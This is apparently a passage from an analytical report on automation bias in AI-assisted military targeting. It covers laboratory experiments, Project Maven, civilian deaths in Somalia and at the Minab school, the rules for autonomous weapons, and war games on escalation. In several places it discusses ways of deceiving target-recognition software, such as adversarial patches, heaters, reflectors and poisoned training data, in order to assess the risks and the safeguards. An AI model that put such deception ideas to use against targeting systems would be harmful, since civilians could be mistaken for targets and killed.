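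This measure counts switches to right and wrong answers alike, so it shows how willing people were to take advice, which is not quite the same as automation bias. When advisers were described as thoroughly tested, people switched their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI. Some apparent trust in machines is probably trust in any adviser who seems competent.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%, but these percentages understate how often wrong advice succeeded.

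| Measure, easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong suggestion, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong suggestion, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model prediction) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched to a wrong suggestion after a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |
| Did not switch to a correct suggestion, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

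The top row divides the mistakes by 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians. These totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which participants got any AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Civilians followed wrong advice 143 times, which is 18% of about 796 wrong-advice rounds. This rate agrees with the statistical model that Kahn and colleagues ran on wrong-advice rounds alone.

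Even that figure includes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to change. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, wrong advice changed a correct answer roughly 11% of the time for cadets and 35% for civilians.

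The bottom row has a similar problem. About half of the rounds came with correct advice, so 44% or 45% of all rounds is nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. A figure that high almost certainly includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer. It is therefore weak evidence for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians are. Aversion can be deadly, though. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew, they say, rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system before shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

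Cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a tested system more is normally sensible, but it could backfire against a deceiver, because the tests may not have included the deceiver's trick.

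Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Those who did took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and knew more about AI than the civilians did. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for knowledge of AI, trust in it, practice scores, age and sex. But a cadet answering a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit is under much less pressure than an operator who expects a rocket attack.

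### Experts on familiar ground

Drone operators examine such images as part of their job, but most participants in these experiments do not. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of people who analyse data with AI help. Nine studies reported automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. Two others tested experts on work they did not normally do. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on familiar tasks, and the studies of experts on familiar tasks that did find it had much weaker evidence.

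Thirteen studies are a small basis for a general rule, and some research on radiologists contradicts it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did part of their ordinary work, rating 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

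That experiment's design may explain part of the result. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. A drone crew would be in much the same position if its software had been right for a month before an adversary first tried to deceive it.

Other medical results fall between these extremes. The experiment in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* closely resembles the border case because the AI marked harmless features of a brain scan as dangerous. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions. The experiment had only nine readers in total, so a few individuals may account for much of the contrast. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of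 diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

People can also read an image correctly and still act on an AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors classified breast images and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow a wrong AI estimate.

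The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* would call this strong automation bias, in which a person follows the machine despite knowing the evidence against it. In the weak form, the person never looks at the evidence. A clearer picture might prevent a mistake by an operator who has not looked properly, but it would do little to stop one who sees ordinary lorries and fires anyway because they assume the software has information they lack.

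### How many false flags get through

The number of civilians at risk depends on how many false labels reach the operator and how many the operator accepts. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use a road and 100 of them are military. If the software correctly labels 95 of those as military and wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,900 as military, 99 of its 194 military labels (51%) are wrong.

If somebody adds 200 civilian vehicles rigged so that the software flags half of them, the number of false flags rises to 199 out of 294, or about two-thirds. The table shows how many of these false flags human operators would fail to catch at the rates found in the experiments.

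| Source of the acceptance rate | False flags accepted | Survivors out of 99, no deception | Survivors out of 199, with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | 8.3% | 8 | 17 |
| Young civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | 18.2% | 18 | 36 |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 54.5% | 54 | 108 |
| Drone task in dim light (Baker and colleagues) | 56.5% | 56 | 112 |
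| Students with a robot (Holbrook and colleagues) | 58.3% | 58 | 116 |
| Online participants with a robot (Holbrook and colleagues) | 67.3% | 67 | 134 |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80.2% | 79 | 160 |

The table cannot be used to rank groups of people, because the rates come from very different tasks and measure different things. The rates for radiologists and for the drone task include people who would have made the mistake without any advice, while the rates for cadets and civilians exclude them. If cadets made their own mistakes as often as in the practice rounds, about 31% of the false flags (62 out of 199) would go uncorrected. The robot's rates count every reversal, including those in which the robot happened to be right.

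The table also omits the 95 true flags. An operator who rejected every flag would protect all the civilians but miss every rocket launcher, and an army expecting an attack would soon replace them. If an experiment reports only how often people resist wrong advice, readers can therefore mistake stubbornness for good judgement.

Better software would remove many ordinary false alarms but might leave the deceptive ones. Suppose engineers cut the false-alarm rate on honest traffic from 1% to 0.1%. In normal times, about 90% of flags would then be right. When the rigged vehicles arrive, more than half of the flags (110 of 205) are wrong again, but by then the operators have learned to expect a system that is rarely wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

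### When the picture is false too

In all of the military-style experiments, the machine's advice was wrong but the images were accurate. The symbols in the drone game meant what they seemed to mean, Baker's harmless objects looked harmless, and the aircraft had the right wings. A participant who saw or remembered the images well enough could have caught the mistake, except in the hardest aircraft rounds, which hid a feature completely.

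These experiments are thus a fair model of an adversarial patch, which fools only the software, but a poor model of the heaters and reflectors. An operator who checks the label "rocket launcher" against the infrared video will see a rocket launcher's heat signature, because the heaters produce one. The operator can examine the video carefully and without automation bias, and still confirm the label.

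None of the experiments tested false coordinates either, and nothing in the image would reveal that kind of error.

The closest evidence on AI mistakes that also look right to people comes from face recognition. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested volunteers on pairs of photographs that commercial software had wrongly matched as the same person. The volunteers did not know what the software had decided. They could catch false matches, but did so less often when the software had used a stricter threshold.

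The likely reason is that a strict threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves pairs of people who look alike. If the same holds for vehicles, an army that raises its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 will send its operators fewer false labels, but each will be harder to recognise as false. Good decoys are designed to produce such labels. However, clear photographs of faces are very different from thermal images of lorries at night, and no one designed the look-alike pairs to deceive.

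A more direct experiment would show trained operators real infrared video of ordinary lorries, disguised lorries and rocket launchers, and show only some of them the software's labels. If both groups mistook the disguised lorries for launchers equally often, the disguise would explain the mistakes. If the operators who saw the labels did so more often, automation bias would be causing additional mistakes.

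### Training and interface design

A popular proposal is to make the software explain its conclusions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, from fields that included medicine and human–computer interaction. It concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among inexperienced people who know little about AI. Even a perfect explanation could mislead an operator about a decoy, because software that showed why it had chosen "rocket launcher" would point to hot spots and radar reflections that were really there.

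Romeo and Conti found more promise in designs that make people check the advice for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to pause and think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They base this on a study in which such measures reduced excessive trust when people planned healthy meals. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people use AI more appropriately and make more accurate decisions if they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's output.

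Answering first may help, but Holbrook's participants did so and still deferred to the robot in most cases when it disagreed. An early opinion probably protects people better when it rests on good evidence than when it rests on a faint memory. In the border case, the video reaches the operator with the label already drawn on it, so the operator can't form an opinion first. An army could ask one reviewer what the unlabelled video shows, but this would take time, and the operator has about a minute.

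People may also need to know more about the situation the AI is assessing. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants assessed a trajectory together with an AI, and the researchers then cut the AI's accuracy from 100% to 60%. Participants who received extra information about the context understood the AI's limits better, which helped them decide when to agree with it. On the border, a flood warning for the valley might be more useful to the operator than a sharper image, since it would provide an innocent explanation for eleven lorries moving at night.

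Baker and colleagues tried a remedy in which participants wore caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain, and a program trained on each person's signals estimated whether that person's answer was right. In dim light with false cues, eight-person team decisions based only on these estimates were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the ordinary vote. The researchers think that the participants' brains had registered the object correctly before the false cue influenced the answer. If so, the method would be of little use against a good decoy, because the first impression would be wrong too. The researchers also calculated the team decisions after the session, not during a live task.

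Training has the weakest direct evidence. The cadets' results are compatible with a benefit from training, but the experiment did not compare trained and untrained cadets. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that commanders test operators in service by deliberately giving them a variety of wrong analyses and seeing whether they catch the mistakes by checking the analyses against other data. If many operators missed the same kind of error, the army could change its procedures, for example by requiring a checklist. The paper illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical military case and reports no trial.

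For the border case, the planted mistakes would have to include disguised vehicles filmed through the drone's own infrared camera. Operators who practised only on absurd labels, such as a bus marked as a tank, would learn to catch mistakes that are obvious in the picture. The drill would also need plenty of real rocket launchers, so that commanders could tell whether operators had learned to recognise the disguises or had just stopped trusting the software.

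## The record of AI-assisted targeting in war

In the experiments, researchers knew which advice was wrong and could count how often people followed it, but hardly anyone has that information about a real strike. The public record of AI-assisted targeting consists of strike counts, leaks from official inquiries and a handful of attacks that journalists have reconstructed. It shows that civilians have died because of old data, loose rules and bad judgement. No one has proved that an enemy deceived a sensor in any of the best-documented cases.

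A strike on civilians can have four causes, and often has more than one. Someone may have deceived the sensor or the software. The records behind the target may have been outdated or wrong. The software may have misread accurate data. Or the rules may have let people fire on thin evidence, in which case the machines and people may all have worked as intended. Officials tend to call all of these mistakes. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) gives examples that include the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Each cause needs its own remedy. A better sensor, for example, can't correct an outdated database entry.

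### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the project's two main parts. One is computer vision, a form of ATR that contractors trained on drone footage and other images to detect people and vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system, which brings data from drones, satellites, radar and text reports into one display. Spoofed camera images would cause harm through the computer vision. An outdated record in the Smart System can lead to a strike even if no camera is pointed at the target.

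In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026), Airwars dated Maven's first major deployment to the war in Ukraine in 2022. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, has since reported that US forces introduced it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. AI may therefore have contributed to strikes that nobody connected with it at the time.

American officials have talked mostly about the speed of AI-assisted targeting. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars. He had also said that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg, using Maven and the Smart System, outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people had to approve 1,000 decisions in an hour, one person could spend 72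 seconds on each, about as long as the operator has in the border case.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Foreign Policy in Focus counts 13,500 US strikes in Iran and says Maven supported almost all of them.

Accuracy figures are scarcer and less favorable. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. The first generation of models did worse, with detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10%, according to Manson's book, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites second-hand. Airwars says accuracy can still fall below 30% in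 deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape.

None of these figures measures the share of Maven's military labels that are wrong, the figure that matters most to the villagers in the border case.

Airwars also says that decoys, snow and dense foliage hinder Maven. This is a rare public indication that battlefield deception has affected recognition software in actual use. The footage of Russian missiles hitting dummies could not show whether software was affected. But it is unclear whether Maven mistook the decoys for real weapons or only became less reliable around them.

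### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi published the study in November 2026 with Airwars and The Intercept, where it appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's arrival in December 2017. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny, a news site that summarised the article. The deaths-per-strike row is calculated from those counts.

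| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the remaining 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The change in the bottom row, from about nine strikes to a little over 30, is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

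The Pentagon wanted Maven to find more targets and speed up the work, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

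The comparison can't separate these causes, because nearly all the strikes in the second period took place under both the new rules and the new technology. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that drawing significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". Looking separately at the months between the change of rules and Maven's introduction would partly help, though there may have been too few strikes in those months to show much. A comparison with a country where the rules changed but Maven wasn't introduced would help more.

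The counts also depend on how people gather them. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars' new database contained 40% more acknowledged US attacks since 2007 than an earlier estimate by another group. Of the 61 events that allegedly harmed civilians, 31 were either confirmed by the US military's Africa Command or rated "fair", for which Airwars requires at least two credible sources. If local reporting improved after 2017, some of the apparent rise could come from better records.

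Shabibi's main finding is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this limited finding and rule out an effect large enough to outweigh everything else that changed. They do not show that Maven caused additional deaths, and they contain no information about deception.

### When the software finds what is there

Better recognition does not necessarily protect civilians. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive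 press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people wrongly decided that it was a threat. The men would have been safer if the software had missed the vehicle. The detection would still count as a success in an accuracy score, and no defence against spoofing would have prevented the human error.

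In other cases the procedure was the problem. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

Israel's campaign in Gaza is the best-known example of hurried approval. A system called Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. According to Airwars, an Israeli intelligence source said that checking each one took 20 seconds and that the human served only as "a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Lavender sorts people by data about them and does not recognise vehicles in images, so it offers little insight into spoofed cameras, but its use suggests that commanders could reduce the acceptance step in the border case to almost nothing. Arab Reform Initiative's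 *Data, Decisions, and Death* examines the software alongside existing Israeli military doctrine and does not treat AI as the only cause of civilian deaths. The Israeli army says these systems make its strikes more precise.

AI could plausibly save civilians, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people in the field expect it to. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites research, covering more than 2,000 incidents, that found misidentification caused half the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Software that recognised civilians reliably might have prevented many of them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom get such features because they seldom ask for them.

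### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes the same total to the local prosecutor's final count. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Reports in the first weeks gave totals of 168 or more.

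Most of the public information about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Several outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The headlines also simplified the findings. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only the AI system in its title, but the findings it describes also include outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm.

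The school had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International that found a wall had appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2018 a football pitch and playground markings were visible from space. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (micaherfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of Bloomberg's findings, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database therefore still listed a military site years after part of the US government had learned of the school.

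The Maven Smart System then included that site among its recommended targets for the first day. Ardent (2026) reports in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, again citing Bloomberg, that the software cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. According to micaherfan, some had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

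This was an unusual kind of automation bias. These staff seem to have relied on the software for a check it was not performing, whereas people in the laboratory accepted a machine's wrong answer to the question in front of them. Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose job was to check, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is probably right if software error is defined narrowly, since Maven seems to have passed on a wrong record without altering it. But after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it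 does not prove fault.

The reported evidence therefore points to stale data, made worse by haste and missing safeguards. Neither Ardent nor micaherfan reports any allegation of spoofing, and these other causes already explain most of what happened. According to Crust News, the New York Times reported in March that Central Command fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. Missiles sent to those coordinates would have hit the school even if every sensor had worked.

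By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report that the military delayed a separate intelligence review. US lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold them back until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

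The American account of the strike also changed. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying that nobody had done it on purpose. Blaming Iran first probably made it harder for a rival to believe that the strike was an honest mistake. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and considered the failure to update the database more than negligence, so a plausible technical explanation did not persuade it that the United States was blameless.

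Minab is much less useful for understanding how a war starts. The missiles hit the school during an attack that had already struck hundreds of targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, so nobody can tell which of Iran's actions were a response to the school strike. Iran's government also did not have to decide on 28 February whether to begin shooting, as B's government does in the border case.

### Water jugs and red crosses

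Software may have mistaken harmless activity for a threat before two strikes on cars. In August 2021, the US military struck a car in Kabul after mistaking water containers that an aid worker had loaded into it for explosives. In November 2023, an Israeli missile in southern Lebanon killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters after their family had loaded water jugs into their car. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raises the possibility that algorithms compared drone video with patterns from old car-bomb attacks and nominated both cars as targets.

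The article also concedes that it is impossible to know how those targets were selected, so this is a conjecture. People can make the same mistake without a computer. Crootof attributes the Kabul strike to confirmation bias among the operators, who read ambiguous evidence as proof of what they already believed. The conjecture is still worth testing because it describes a kind of error that deception could exploit. If software treats the loading of heavy containers as a warning sign, an adversary could arrange for civilians to receive some without tampering with any sensor.

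Just Security's complaint about testing is better supported. The Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal, which give people and objects special legal protection, appear to be missing from training data or treated as background. Aid convoys are also easy to mistake for military ones because they travel in organised columns, sometimes in armoured vehicles, with heavy radio traffic and regular contact with armed groups.

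The article proposes a pass/fail test in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present, and calls for commanders to certify that a system suits local conditions before they use it. A strict version of that test would make it easy for an enemy to hide a rocket launcher by painting an emblem on it. The article acknowledges that enemies may misuse emblems, which the law of armed conflict forbids, or poison training data to provoke public condemnation, but argues that an enemy's crime does not cancel the duty to protect civilians. A workable compromise might be for an emblem to trigger a slower human review without automatically ruling out the strike. This would protect aid workers better than the villagers in the border case, whose lorries carry no emblem.

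### The weapons directive and its gap

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must show that the weapons work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, which ought to include spoofing. Lawyers must review the weapons, and most autonomous ones also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

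These conditions apply to weapons, and Maven is not one. It recommends a target, a person approves it, and a missile flies to the coordinates. Critics object that the most important judgement, what the target is, can therefore come from software that was never put through the directive's tests. The UN definition of an autonomous weapon has the same gap. It covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target, so it would exclude Maven, according to Bot Mutiny. At a UN conference in November 2026, states were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on such weapons.

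Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that a human must already approve strikes recommended by decision-support systems. Whoever authorises a strike must obey the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, whether the recommendation came from a computer or a junior analyst. Extending a weapons directive to every system that informs a commander could also cover maps and spreadsheets.

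Human approval does not always involve a real check, which weakens the reply. Ardent reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. If so, the safeguard was in place and failed. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Crootof also rejects the idea that a human in the loop solves the problem, but criticizes the whole process of choosing targets more than the software. On that view, a new rule for AI would achieve little unless the Pentagon also restored the civilian-harm staff it has cut.

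The president's deadline for updating the directive's wording fell in early September. A new definition of an autonomous weapon would not by itself bring Maven under the testing requirements, because Maven would still only recommend targets. The Pentagon would have to extend those requirements to software that proposes targets. Meanwhile, it has made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a long-term status that secures its funding and extends its use across the armed forces.

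### Telling a trick from a mistake

Outside investigators often can't establish even whether AI contributed to a strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, a Central Command official, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the military later accepted having killed a civilian. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

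Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. The lack of spoofing cases in the official record is therefore weak evidence that spoofing does not happen in war. The machine's role can remain in dispute even in an old and heavily investigated case. Crootof writes that the crew of the USS Vincennes trusted a wrong label from their combat system, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected a correct one.

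Investigators would need several kinds of record to tell deception from an ordinary mistake.

| Record | What would suggest deception | What would suggest an ordinary mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensor data | Heat or radar echoes that do not fit the vehicle's real structure | A normal scene that the software misread |
| The exact version of the model, with its training data | An error that appears only with one particular pattern | Similar errors on many unaltered images |
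| Raw satellite-navigation signals and the aircraft's other motion sensors | A false position that the motion sensors contradict | Agreement between the instruments |
| Target database with the date and author of every change | A change that no authorised person made | An old entry that nobody corrected |
| Network logs | An intruder who altered images or labels on their way to the operator | Identical data at both ends |
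| Debris at the site | Heaters, reflectors or a printed pattern | Nothing out of place |

A recording of the operator's screen, with the time of each decision, would show what the software displayed and whether the operator looked at the evidence. Investigators also need the written rules in force at the time, or they may blame a machine for a strike that the rules permitted.

Some of this information would be easy to keep. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and the military could copy that notice into the file on each strike. Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting algorithms contributed to civilian harm, and which ones, even if they only supported a decision. That would answer the question about al-Rawi, but it would not reveal a spoofed sensor unless the military also kept the underlying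 data.

With the original image and the same version of the software, investigators could cover the suspicious part of the image, run the recognition again, and see whether the label changed. They would need to cover other parts too, for comparison, since in the laboratory even a plain marking often disrupted a detector. They would need a different test for heaters under a tarpaulin, because software that labels a rocket launcher's heat pattern "rocket launcher" is working as designed. The debris would be the most important evidence in that case, but the missile may have destroyed it.

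In the border case, B's investigators would depend on A for all evidence except the debris. If A had kept only the operator's video and discarded the more detailed images the software processed, even A's engineers might be unable to reproduce the label.

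## Survey experiments and war games on how officials respond

After the strike on the convoy, State A might tell State B that a software error caused it. Researchers have used surveys and war games to study how national security professionals react to similar events. The results suggest that blaming a machine is a worse excuse than blaming a person. But the studies rely heavily on American participants, and none includes an actor who deliberately deceives the system.

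### Less trust and less forgiveness

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments on how American national security experts make decisions in a crisis between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also considered retaliation more deserved when a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops by accident than when the accident involved only human operators.

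Both reactions show distrust of AI, but they have opposite effects on the risk of escalation. Distrust makes A's officials slower to act on an AI label, which protects the villagers, and makes B's officials more likely to retaliate if A fires anyway. Suppose the use of AI lowers the chance of a mistaken strike by a quarter and raises the chance of retaliation after one by a third. The overall chance of a mistaken strike followed by retaliation then stays about the same, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. If A's caution lowers the chance of a strike by only a tenth, the overall chance increases when the chance of retaliation rises by more than about 11%.

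The caution in A may well be a weaker effect than the anger of B's officials, which can build all night. An official who doubts an intelligence report can often wait for another, but the operator on the border has about a minute, and many of the laboratory volunteers who received wrong machine advice followed it.

The finding about retaliation doesn't mean that A should hide its software's role. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg compared two kinds of accident, whereas B may suspect that A attacked deliberately. Suppose that 80% of B's officials would favour retaliation for a deliberate attack, 40% for a software error and 30% for a human one. (These figures are invented, and the experiment supports only the order of the last two.) A would then gain a lot by persuading B that A's software had failed, and slightly more by blaming a tired operator. That gives A a reason to hide the software's role,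 but if B later found out, it would have good grounds to doubt the rest of A's story.

The judgement may be harsher partly because a government chooses to deploy a machine, whereas a tired operator's mistake is mainly the operator's fault. Deception makes blame harder to assign, since A could blame the deceiver and B could answer that A should not have armed a system that a few heaters could fool.

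Attitudes may also change as people get used to AI. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people often overestimate new technologies during an early period of hype and later underestimate them, which he calls a "trust gap". During the hype, B would find it hard to believe that A's software had failed. In a trust gap, B would believe it easily but might blame A more for using software that people didn't trust. So B might not become more forgiving as it learned more about AI.

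### When the machine is the victim

War games by one of the same researchers found much more restraint when an uncrewed machine was destroyed. For *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), 28 people with military experience played in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to propose to a senior commander how to respond. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia, which was in a territorial dispute with the American ally Dakastan, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

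All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunian targets, and an Army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. One of these teams agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The drone teams proposed measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

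Seven games is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35.

Anger only partly explained the teams' decisions. They mostly discussed how to prevent further attacks, the effect on America's reputation and how Katunia might respond. Teams that lost a drone worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, but they thought an airstrike would go too far. In a follow-up survey, 158 American officers read a similar story and chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even if the pilot survived.

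These results give little reason to expect restraint from B after the strike on the convoy. A's drone has no crew, but the strike killed the villagers, and the players' remarks suggest that officers expect such deaths to provoke a response. A fighter pilot on one of the drone teams opposed airstrikes because they carried a "high risk of casualties" among Katunia's people, which could lead to further escalation.

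The games are more useful for judging what A would do next. B could answer the strike by shooting down one of A's drones, putting A in the position of the four teams that lost a Predator. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later book, which calls such incidents "new rungs on the escalation ladder". Another of Lin-Greenberg's war games supports the idea that leaders are more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect a mild response. Shelling an airfield, as B does in the border case, is riskier because it could kill A's ground crew. But B's government might find it hard to tell grieving families that it had destroyed only a drone in return.

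Katunia's intent was never in doubt in the games. Everyone knew it had fired a missile at an aircraft, and the teams only had to decide how to respond.

### War games with autonomous weapons

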